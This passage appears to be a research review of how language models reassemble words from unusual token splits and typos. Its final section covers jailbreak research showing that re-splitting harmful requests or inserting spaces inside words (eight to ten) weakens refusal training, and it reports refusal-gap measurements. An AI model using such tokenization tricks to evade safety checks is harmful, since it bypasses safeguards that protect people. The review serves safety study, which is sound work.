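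The evidence for the MLP's role is also harder to interpret than the evidence for attention's. When the last pieces differ, patching in the MLP output from "folder" copies information about `lder` itself as well as any combination of `fo` and `lder`. When the last pieces were the same, the patch added no new information about that piece and closed much less of the gap. Some of the 53% may therefore reflect the identity of the last piece. Patching in the MLP output from a different word that ends in `lder` would help separate the two effects.

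Other MLPs contribute besides the one in Layer 1. When Busigin and Pinter set the Layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, still well above the typical failed split. Removing the Layer 0 MLP lowered canonicity by a similar amount, but removing any single MLP after Layer 3 left it above 0.93.

### What attention carries to the last piece

Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. In Layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, three heads contribute the most. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three at once closed 39%, well above the 24% that the separate results add up to, so their contributions reinforce each other.

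An attention head can affect the result through the weight it gives to each earlier position or through the content it takes from that position. Busigin and Pinter patched the weights and the content separately and found that almost the whole effect came from the content, which the head calculates from the first piece.

The vectors that the three heads write are still far from the whole word's input vector, with an average cosine of only 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-2-7B, typically have a cosine about 0.016 above or below zero. The heads therefore push the last position slightly but consistently towards the right word. The strength of this push predicts moderately well whether the model rebuilds the word successfully.

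The signal cannot simply be a general sign of successful rebuilding, because `fo` produces almost the same attention output in "folder" and "food", yet the model rebuilds only "folder" well.

Kaplan and colleagues had already found a matching pattern in the attention weights, using ordinary text in which the tokenizer splits 5,571 words in two. In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word attends more to the piece before it than a single-token word attends to the token before it, but in layers 3 to 17 it attends less. The model seems to collect information from the earlier piece in the first two layers and then mostly stop attending to it.

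### Words in three or more pieces

A word split into more pieces takes more layers to rebuild, but not proportionally more. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of words that differ only in their first piece, such as `ant`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion` and `part`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion`, and patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words.

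The distance between the differing piece and the last piece matters, as well as the number of pieces. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

The middle pieces help pass information along. To show this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the patching, replacing the residual stream at a middle piece in a successful run with the one from the failed run. Both runs have the same token there, so any harm to the last position must come from information that the middle piece had picked up from the first piece.

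In words split into five pieces, each middle position contributed within a window of two or three layers. The window moved about one layer deeper with each position, as one would expect if each position passes information to the next.

The middle pieces matter more in longer words. Replacing all of them at Layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Canonicity doesn't fall to zero even when a model rebuilds a word badly, so the 21% drop is more than 21% of the largest possible drop. In the five-piece words, replacing all the middle pieces together lowered canonicity by 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing one position at a time. This suggests that when one position is replaced, the others can partly compensate.

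The middle positions may combine pieces as well as pass on the first one. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before they assemble the whole word. In `ant`, `ic`, `ipa`, `tion`, the position of `ic` could already represent "antic". The last position would then receive partly assembled words instead of separate pieces. The relay experiment fits this idea but doesn't test it.

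A model has the most to reassemble when text is split into single letters. Yang and colleagues gave such text to three newer instruct models and measured how many of the text's canonical tokens could be recovered at each layer. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five vocabulary entries closest to the vector at any position in that layer. On ARC-Easy, the best layer recovered 96.8% of the tokens in Gemma-2-9B, 69.9% in Llama-3.2-3B and 53.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

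When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the letters of the same token in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models. Accuracy also fell considerably when they blocked this attention from the early layers onwards, but much less when they started later. Removing the component of the vectors that points towards the recovered token also lowered accuracy when they started in the early layers, which suggests that the models use the rebuilt words to answer questions.

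However, the amount of recovery doesn't explain the differences between model families. Qwen recovered the smallest share of tokens but lost the least accuracy with single letters, while Llama recovered more and lost the most. Timing may partly explain this, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. The method may also underestimate Qwen's recovery, since it finds a word only if the model's internal vector resembles the word's input vector.

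### How the model encodes position

To rebuild a word, attention has to find the pieces just before the last one. It has no built-in sense of order, so developers add information about position in one of several ways:

- Learned absolute encoding gives each position in the text its own learned vector and adds it to the token's vector. GPT-2 uses this method.
- RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their positions, so that the comparison depends on the distance between two tokens.
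- ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers the attention score of a token in proportion to its distance.

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families. They found both stages in every model, but at different depths. The table shows the first layer at which patching the last position closed at least 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
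|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5 to 10 | 8 to 14 | 11 to 17 |

The six RoPE models (GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Pythia) all finish rebuilding words earlier than the five models with learned positions. Size doesn't explain this, because both groups include models with about one billion and about seven billion parameters. The tokenizer and training data alone don't explain it either, because GPT-J shares both with GPT-Neo-1.3B, yet for words split into two pieces it reaches 80% at Layer 1, compared with Layer 5 for GPT-Neo.

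Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous token directly. With learned absolute positions, the model would first have to work out the distance from two position numbers, which could take several layers. They say they haven't tested this explanation.

BLOOM-7B1, the only model with ALiBi, fits this explanation poorly, since ALiBi also provides relative distance. Busigin and Pinter describe BLOOM as an intermediate case, which is fair for words split into two pieces. With four pieces, though, it needs until layer 17 of 30, a larger share of its layers than any other model tested.

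The comparison also has few independent cases, because the twelve models include several sizes of the same family. None of the models is newer than 2024. Training two models that differ only in their position encoding would be a much stronger test.

### What GPT-2's weights show

Part of the first stage is visible without running a model at all. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the weights of the first attention layer in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Its input at each position is the token's vector *e* plus the position's vector *p*. An attention score compares two such sums, so it can be multiplied out into separate terms. The most relevant one for words is

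e_i · W · e_j,

where *i* is the current token, *j* is an earlier one, and W contains the head's learned weights. (The full formula also divides by the spread of the values in the two input vectors.) This term shows how strongly one token attracts attention from another, whatever their positions.

Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as `iens` and calculated the term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, `sap` (with a space before it) and `Al` scored highest, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". With "Jackson" as the current token, the same head gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The weights therefore link parts of names as well as parts of words.

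A more general test measured whether high scores pick out token pairs common in a large collection of web text. Head 7 scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other heads have different functions. Head 1, for example, scored only 0.40 and mostly attends to tokens identical to the current one.

Two further terms depend only on position. One rises steadily towards the current token and the other oscillates, but together they favour nearby tokens. This predisposes the first layer to attend to matching pieces close by. In real text, head 7 does give most weight to the nearest tokens.

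This result also bears on Busigin and Pinter's explanation for why learned positions are slower. GPT-2 has learned absolute positions, yet its first layer can already favour nearby tokens, so the problem can't be that such models start with no information about distance. The explanation may still be right, because favouring several nearby tokens is less precise than selecting the previous one, and Busigin and Pinter tested only larger versions of GPT-2.

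The weights show where attention would go, but not what information it carries or what the MLP then does with it. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a single-token word needs no assembly, so the model must somehow reduce this kind of attention for such words, and they haven't found how it does this.

### Whether the MLP looks up words or composes them

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Busigin and Pinter that attention collects the pieces before the MLP acts on them. Kaplan and colleagues say the MLP then retrieves the word from an inner lexicon stored in its weights, while Busigin and Pinter say it composes the word through a continuous calculation.

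The idea of retrieval goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the MLP's output, leaving out a constant, as

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i,

where *x* is the input vector. Each k_i is a learned vector called a key, and each v_i is a learned vector called a value. The function *f* sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the MLP adds to the residual stream. One key could, for instance, respond to `or` with information from `po`, and its value could then write "poor".

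Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to simple features such as the last word. For example, one key in the first layer responded to passages that ended in "substitutes".

Kaplan and colleagues found signs of such retrieval in Llama-2-7B. In their test with typos, the MLP's output at some layer resembled the original word in 70% of cases, usually a few layers before the residual stream did. They then split words such as "eating" into `eat` and `ing` and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs made almost no difference.

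That result is partly built into the method, because removing the outputs that point towards a word makes the remaining vector point towards it less. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how well the model can use the word. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked Llama for their capitals. It answered 88% correctly with the split names, 74% after they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name.

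The MLPs help write the word into the residual stream, and the model uses it. But this doesn't show whether the MLPs retrieved the word or computed it from its pieces, since the word would appear in their output either way.

Busigin and Pinter base their argument against retrieval on a different experiment, in which they multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal strength, and then declined. Because they saw no threshold, plateau or step, they conclude that the MLP cannot be retrieving a discrete entry.

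This conclusion doesn't follow, because they scaled the MLP's output after the MLP had produced it. Even if the MLP had selected exactly one stored word, gradually scaling up that word's vector would have a gradual effect.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the whole word points in the direction (1, 0), and the residual stream before the MLP is (4, 3). The MLP retrieves a single stored entry, (1, −3), either fully or not at all. Adding α times this entry to the residual stream gives (4 + α, 3 − 3α).

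| α | Resulting vector | Cosine with the whole word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (4.5, 1.5) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (5, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (6, −3) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (8, −9) | 0.66 |

The similarity rises smoothly to a peak at the normal strength and then declines, as in the experiment, even though the retrieval was completely discrete. In the real model, many more layers process the result before the measurement, and they could add a step. But the absence of a step is not evidence of how the MLP chose its output.

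A better test would change the MLP's input, for example by gradually strengthening the signal that attention brings from `po`. If the word appeared suddenly at a certain strength, that would suggest all-or-nothing retrieval. A gradual response would count against all-or-nothing retrieval but not against the kind Geva and colleagues describe, because in their formula a key that matches twice as well contributes twice as much of its value.

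They described a layer as combining many entries rather than looking up a single one. They found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the next token favoured by the layer's combined output was not the one favoured by any single value. Kaplan and colleagues likewise call the lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors and can store the same word in more than one layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses essentially the same formula and calls retrieval one interpretation of it.

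Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe the same calculation. It is unclear whether the MLP's weights contain entries for particular words or a more general method for combining pieces, and there is evidence for both. Real words and nonwords made of the same pieces produce clearly different vectors, so the model must have learned something about particular words, though not necessarily in its early MLPs.

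The tokenizer never splits a correctly spelled "folder" into `fo` and `lder`, so the model could hardly have memorised that pair during training. Yet it rebuilds the word with a canonicity of 0.94. If it does look the word up, the keys must respond to something more general than the exact pair of tokens, such as the spelling the two pieces share with the whole word.

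## Where early assembly fails, and what later layers repair

The early layers of Llama-2-7B rebuild "folder" well from `fo` and `lder`, but they fail to rebuild "food" from `fo` and `od`. Such failures affect the model's next prediction. Splits in the top fifth by canonicity led to the same most likely next token as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth.

### What follows a badly rebuilt word

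Busigin and Pinter also compared the full next-token probabilities after the split word and after the intact one, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.09 for the top fifth of splits and 1.86 for the bottom fifth. Across all splits, the rank correlation between canonicity and divergence was −0.86, where −1 would mean that divergence always fell as canonicity rose.

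The 78% probably understates how well the best splits work. The words had no context, and after a single word many continuations are about equally likely. After `g`, `ender`, for example, the model's top prediction is a comma at 7.0%, just ahead of a hyphen at 6.6%, so a tiny change could turn that match into a mismatch.

Two splits of the same word can lead to very different predictions. When "advanced" is split into `ad` and `vanced`, Llama predicts words such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. When it is split into `advance` and `d`, Llama predicts `raft` and `iet`, apparently because it processes the `d` as the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter give more examples, chosen from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst splits.

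| Word | Best split (canonicity) | Divergence | Worst split (canonicity) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | `sh`, `own` (0.96) | 0.06 | `show`, `n` (0.29) | 4.51 |
| median | `med`, `ian` (0.92) | 0.31 | `media`, `n` (0.26) | 5.85 |
| gender | `g`, `ender` (0.98) | 0.05 | `ge`, `nder` (0.36) | 3.85 |
| cried | `c`, `ried` (0.92) | 0.27 | `cr`, `ied` (0.29) | 4.26 |

After `show`, `n`, the model predicts "nights", and after `media`, `n`, it predicts "nation". The splits `advance`, `d` and `show`, `n` fail even though they separate a verb from its ending, as a linguist would prefer. One likely reason is that the tokenizer never produces these splits for correctly spelled text, so the model has had little chance to learn that a lone `d` can complete "advance". A single letter also gives much less information about the word than `vanced` does.

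Most splits do less harm than these. In Kaplan and colleagues' test on capital cities, splitting a country's name in two lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy only from 95% to 88%.

### Predicting failure from an early layer

If the early layers do most of the rebuilding, their vectors should already show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal vectors. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the vectors at the last piece within each group. The probe is the direction from one average to the other,

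d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖.

The score of a new split word is h · d, where h is the word's vector in the same layer. A high score predicts success. For Llama-2-7B, the score is computed at Layer 2, the third of 32 layers.

They report accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For example, if three successes score 5, 4 and 2, and two failures score 3 and 1, the success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 2 versus 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

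The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe fitted only to isolated words still reached 0.91 on other words in sentences. With randomly shuffled labels, the result fell to chance. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

These figures are for an easy version of the problem, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The probe also predicts canonicity, which is only indirectly related to whether the model will make a mistake.

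The probe may also have learned which last pieces tend to cause failure. Splits of the same word never appeared in both the training and test data, but splits with the same last piece could, such as `show`, `n` and `media`, `n`. The AUROC rises over the first few layers, so the probe probably detects more than the last token. Comparing it with a classifier that sees only the two tokens would show how much more it detects.

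Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tried to predict whether a model will answer a damaged question correctly. They tested five instruct models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions about science, everyday knowledge and the content of a passage. They deleted words, replaced words with function words such as "the", shuffled the inner letters of words, or inserted irrelevant sentences.

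A probe on the output of the first layer predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.78. Flagging the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk caught 2.6 times as many failures as flagging 10% at random, but it still missed about 74% of all failures. The probe might partly detect difficult questions instead of damage that the model can't repair.

### What the tests of assembly leave out

Busigin and Pinter could test only words with a single-token form, but in ordinary use a model mainly has to assemble words without one.

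Kaplan and colleagues tested such words and could not recover 23% of them from any layer of Llama-2-7B. The model may never have assembled these words, or it may have represented them in a form the test couldn't detect. The test inserts a vector from a later layer at the start of a new run, where the model normally receives input vectors, so some failures could come from that mismatch.

The real words that the word/nonword classifier rejected were often rare, which gives some support to the first explanation. The classifier also accepted some nonwords that resemble real words, such as "quadruropic". Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B recovered a larger share of words than Llama-2-7B, so the 23% figure doesn't apply to language models in general.

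The vectors that the test did recover are good enough to replace the original tokens. Kaplan and colleagues added them to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary as new entries, each standing for a whole word, and briefly trained only these entries. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% with its original vocabulary. On the added words alone, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.4%. The new entries cut the number of input tokens by 10.5% to 14.5% across this and two other datasets.

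Low canonicity doesn't prove failure, since the model still predicted the usual next token for about a quarter of the splits in the lowest fifth. It may have represented the meaning of some of these words with a vector unlike the one for the intact word.

Conversely, a model may not use every word that researchers can recover from its vectors. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B text split into single letters, most canonical tokens became recoverable only in the later layers, and removing the corresponding part of the vectors there hardly affected accuracy. Removing the roughly one quarter that were recoverable early lowered accuracy much more. In this model, at least, rebuilding a word late seems to help little.

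### Where a typo could be repaired

Combining the pieces correctly is not enough when the word contains a wrong letter. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of "development", which is a single token, while the misspelling "develfopment" is split into `dev`, `elf`, `op` and `ment`. The model has to disregard both the extra f and the usual meaning of `elf`.

A model might correct typos by comparing letters, but according to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, models can reliably use what they know about a token's letters only from the middle layers on. This could be one reason why the early layers handle typos less well than unusual splits, although the paper's experiments tested whether models could spell words, not whether they could correct them.

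Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether context helps, and found that removing up to 100 tokens of preceding text made recovery only slightly less successful. *Word Form Matters* reports a similar result for scrambled letters, but neither test rules out that a model resolves the word at a later position.

Garg and Beck used activation patching to look for such effects across positions. They ran a damaged prompt, replaced the vectors at some positions with those from the undamaged prompt, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In the early layers, patching the damaged positions had the largest effect. In later layers, patching the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the end nearly all the effect came from the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

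The same shift occurred in a ten-layer model without MLPs trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In its first layer, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the undamaged positions had the larger effect.

This pattern, which Garg and Beck describe as two phases of repair, would probably appear even if the model repaired nothing. Patching a damaged position in the first layer is almost the same as correcting the prompt. After several layers, attention has carried the effects of the damage to other positions, so patching the original one comes too late. Any change to a prompt that alters the answer should produce a similar shift. Repeating the test with questions changed so that their correct answers differ could show whether anything in the pattern is specific to repair.

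The number-sequence model is better evidence that repair doesn't require training on damaged text. It was trained on sequences without errors, yet it predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were damaged. But such a sequence repeats the same rule throughout, whereas the decisive word may appear only once in an ordinary sentence.

Garg and Beck also switched off attention heads in this model. Removing all eight heads in a layer left accuracy close to normal on average across layers. Repair therefore doesn't seem to depend on any one set of heads, though the average could hide a large effect in a single layer.

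### Typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that respond to typos. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models again had to name a word from its definition, which contained one typo.

They first searched for neurons. A neuron here is one term of the MLP formula in the previous section, and its activation is f(x · k_i), the strength with which the input matches the key. They averaged each neuron's activation at the altered word and just before the answer, separately for correct words, split words and misspelled ones. The neuron's typo score is

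Δ = typo − max(correct, split).

Tsuji and colleagues scored each neuron by taking its average activation for misspelled words and subtracting its average for correct words or for split words, whichever was larger. A neuron that averages 0.9 for misspelled words, 0.5 for split words and 0.2 for correct ones scores 0.4. Subtracting the larger average excludes neurons that respond only to extra tokens. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

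They then set these neurons to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy each model lost without its typo neurons than without the random ones.

| Model | Correct text | Text with a typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 |
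| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | 11 |
| Average | 10.6 | 11.6 |

Switching these neurons off reduced the models' accuracy almost as much on correct text as on misspelled text, so the neurons do more than repair typos. This supports Tsuji and colleagues' suggestion that they also process grammar and word form in general. Only three of the Qwen models lost clearly more accuracy on misspelled text, by 5 points each, so a smaller part of the effect may be specific to typos in those models.

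A neuron may also respond strongly because a typo has disturbed it, not because it helps repair the typo. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### The roles claimed for different layers

All ten models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Gemma also had many in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama and Qwen had many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that early or late layers can repair typos from nearby tokens, and that the middle layers do the main repair using the wider context.

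Tsuji and colleagues base the roles of the early, middle and late typo neurons mainly on which layers the neurons are in. The interpretation comes from earlier work, especially a 2024 proposal by Lad and colleagues that early layers assemble words, middle layers add information from context and prepare predictions, and the last layers remove noise. Tsuji and colleagues didn't switch off each group separately, which would have tested whether it does what they claim.

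For each Gemma model, the study compared 100 definitions that the model solved despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong because of the typo. In all three model sizes, typo neurons about 20% to 40% of the way through the layers were more common when the model succeeded. This is the best evidence in the study that these layers help with repair. In the two larger models, typo neurons in the early layers were more common when the model failed, which counts against the idea that those neurons repair typos.

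### Typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head focuses on a few tokens instead of spreading its attention evenly. They took each head's value on misspelled text and again subtracted its value on correct or split text, whichever was larger. The largest negative scores were about ten times the size of the largest positive ones. They conclude that heads handle typos by attending more widely to the context.

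But the formula is biased toward negative scores. Suppose a head's concentration is 0.60 for correct text, 0.64 for split text and 0.62 for misspelled text. The typo value lies between the other two, yet the score is 0.62 − 0.64 = −0.02. Random variation alone would therefore make the average score negative, as it was in all ten models. This bias doesn't affect the choice of typo neurons in the same way, because Tsuji and colleagues selected only neurons with high positive scores.

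Switching off heads gave inconsistent results. Removing 1.5% of the heads left Gemma 2 27B able to solve 69% of the correctly spelled definitions when those were typo heads, but only 35% when they were random heads. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 46% and 97%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy fell to between 8% and 13% in both cases. Some heads are evidently essential for any text, so the comparison depends on whether the random set happened to include them, and each experiment ran only once.

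One published example also shows why the task is a weak test of repair. Gemma 2 9B had to find "unrefined" from the definition "not refined or processed", with "processed" misspelled as "pbrocessed". A head in layer 5 linked words with related meanings, which Tsuji and colleagues describe as typical repair from context. But the definition still contained the intact word "refined", which is almost the answer, so the model could have succeeded without working out the misspelled word.

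### When the usual split suggests the wrong word

Unusual splits and typos give a model unfamiliar tokens. A canonical split can also mislead it if the tokens are familiar words the writer didn't intend. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects such cases in Chinese and English.

One of the Chinese sentences says that eating too many grapes makes your teeth hurt. The adjacent characters for "grape" and "tooth" together spell "Portugal". Because no space marks the boundary, a tokenizer with a token for "Portugal" may choose it. In English, the researchers had to leave out a space to create a similar ambiguity. In "He movestable to another place", "movestable" is split into `move` and `stable` instead of `moves` and `table`.

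The test had 44 questions in Chinese and 14 in English about such sentences. The models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, did poorly. In Chinese, GPT-4 got 50% of the questions wrong, GPT-4o got 61% wrong, and ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest model, got 98% wrong. In English, GPT-4 got 57% wrong.

The English percentages are unreliable because the test had so few questions. Llama-3-70B got 64% of them wrong on the researchers' own machines but 43% wrong through an online service, a difference of three questions. Some of the English sentences would also confuse people, because the missing space makes them ambiguous.

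A larger Chinese set has 231 questions, which the researchers generated with GPT-4 and then filtered. They mainly kept sentences where a model had used the misleading word in its answer, so the error rates don't show how often models make this error in ordinary Chinese. The conditions for this error are common, though, because many Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token.

The most useful comparison is between Qwen-7B and Qwen1.5-72B, which have the same Chinese vocabulary. Qwen-7B got 80% of the 231 questions wrong, and Qwen1.5-72B got 40% wrong. The researchers found that both models had received the same misleading tokens on the questions that only the larger model answered correctly. The larger model must have overcome the split inside the network, probably with help from the rest of the sentence. The size of the difference is less certain, because the filtering may have selected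 sentences that were especially hard for Qwen-7B, and the two models differ in their training.

The study doesn't establish how much of the difficulty comes from the token split. A test would give each model the same sentence split at the intended boundary, as `moves`, `table`, and check whether it then answers correctly.

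## Why refusal training can miss a request that the model understands

Even when a model recovers the words of a split request, it may not treat the request as it would in ordinary tokens. In particular, it may answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The usual explanation has three premises:

1. Pretraining covers a huge variety of text, so the model can recover the meaning of much text in unusual splits.
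2. The model learns to refuse later, from far fewer examples, almost all of them in ordinary text.
3. What it learns there doesn't fully carry over to unusual splits.

If all three hold, the model will understand some requests well enough to answer them but fail to refuse them because they are too unfamiliar. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave an early version of this argument in *Jailbroken* (2023), under the name "mismatched generalization".

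The third premise doesn't follow from the other two. Supervised fine-tuning also uses ordinary text, yet the fine-tuned models that Zheng and colleagues tested could answer letter-by-letter requests fluently. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why answering carries over better than refusing. The reason may be that a model answers nearly every request by default and refuses only if it detects an exception. If an unusual split weakened that detection, the model would answer.

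### Unchanged text and altered text

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that three small models, with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters, complied more with harmful requests when the same text was split into tokens in some non-canonical ways. On one public set of requests, the average compliance score rose from about 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1.

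They suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less likely mainly when a request is split into its canonical tokens, so the training works less well on other splits. To check that models still understand other splits, they gave them 15 multiple-choice questions in random splits. Accuracy fell smoothly as the splits moved further from the canonical form. They also measured compliance with one harmful request as its splits moved further from that form. Llama's compliance score rose and then fell, perhaps because the most distant splits no longer conveyed the request. This fits their explanation, but a single request is little evidence, and the two tests used different inputs.

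Li, Wu and Liu (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the argument in more detail in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. Unlike Geh and colleagues, they changed the text itself.

| | Geh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | only the split | the text, mostly through spaces inside words |
| Model size | 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters | 4 to 8 billion in the main tests |
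| Test of understanding | 15 ordinary questions | 20 broken-up words |
| Measure of refusal | a score for the whole answer | scores of possible first tokens, then a judge's label |

The second premise is almost certainly true when only the token split changes and the text stays the same. Safety datasets store text, which the tokenizer encodes canonically, so a model would see other splits in safety training only if the developer re-split the text on purpose. Text with extra spaces could occur in safety data, and it is also harder to understand because the spaces falsely mark where words begin. The tests by Li and colleagues are therefore only indirect evidence about unchanged text.

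### The refusal gap

Li and colleagues measure the tendency to refuse by the scores that the model gives to possible first tokens of its answer:

refusal gap = (score of the best refusing token) − (score of the best complying token).

The gap is the highest score among six refusing tokens, such as "Sorry", minus the highest score among four complying ones, such as "Sure". When the gap is positive, the best refusing token is more likely than the best complying one. Because the model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, a gap of 2 makes the refusing token about 7 times as likely, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

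*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses a similar score based on probabilities, but selects the refusal tokens from the words a model actually uses to begin its answers to harmful requests. A fixed list can miss other ways of refusing. The list Li and colleagues use also includes "I", which can begin a helpful answer too.

Across four models and 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the gap predicted refusal with an overall AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.66 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the gap is a poor guide to whether that model will refuse.

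A positive gap can be misleading. Mistral-7B's gap was positive for all 50 requests in the main test, but the model refused only 52 of the 100 requests in the validation test. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the same version of Mistral complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests on another benchmark. Because Mistral refused few harmful requests to begin with, it is a weak test of whether unusual tokens cause a model to stop refusing.

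### What safety training adds

Li and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of three models on the same 50 requests, all in ordinary text, to find out where the gap comes from. The table shows the average gap.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 | +9.0 |

The base models received the requests as plain text. In the chat format, Qwen's base gap fell to −0.3, so the measure depends partly on the format. But the difference between base and instruct models is much larger than that.

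Li and colleagues conclude that later training creates the refusal signal, and that weak representations of rare tokens, left over from pretraining, don't explain why the signal collapses. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Later training could build a strong refusal signal that depends on how well the model represents certain words. If unfamiliar tokens weakened those representations, the signal would collapse even though the base model had hardly any refusal signal.

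*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies a direction in the internal vectors of chat models that controls refusal. In four base models, the vectors for harmful requests already pointed along the direction found in the corresponding chat model, while those for harmless requests did not. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction doesn't account for all refusals, but the earlier result still suggests that base models can distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, and that later training connects this distinction to refusal. With unusual tokens, a model could fail to make the distinction or to connect it to refusal.

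### What the public safety data contain

Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for text deliberately broken up with extra spaces, mixed capitals or leetspeak (digits in place of similar-looking letters). They found none. If the examples are representative and the search can detect such text, it makes up at most about one in 10,000 examples, with 95% confidence.

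The program often misses light changes to the text. On artificial test cases, it found all the leetspeak and 99% of the mixed capitals. It also found every case with ten inserted spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. Li and colleagues argue that these misses matter little because the changes that reliably collapse the refusal signal use at least ten spaces, but eight were enough to collapse it in their main example.

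The search also didn't cover ordinary misspellings, so the data may still contain them. Training on those misspellings might help a model learn to refuse broken-up requests.

The larger uncertainty is whether the public datasets resemble the ones that developers used. The developers of these models haven't published their safety data, as *Refuse without Refusal* also points out, and a company that knows about such requests may well have added examples of them. The search therefore supports the second premise for public data, but the premise remains an assumption for the tested models.

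### Which changes weaken refusal

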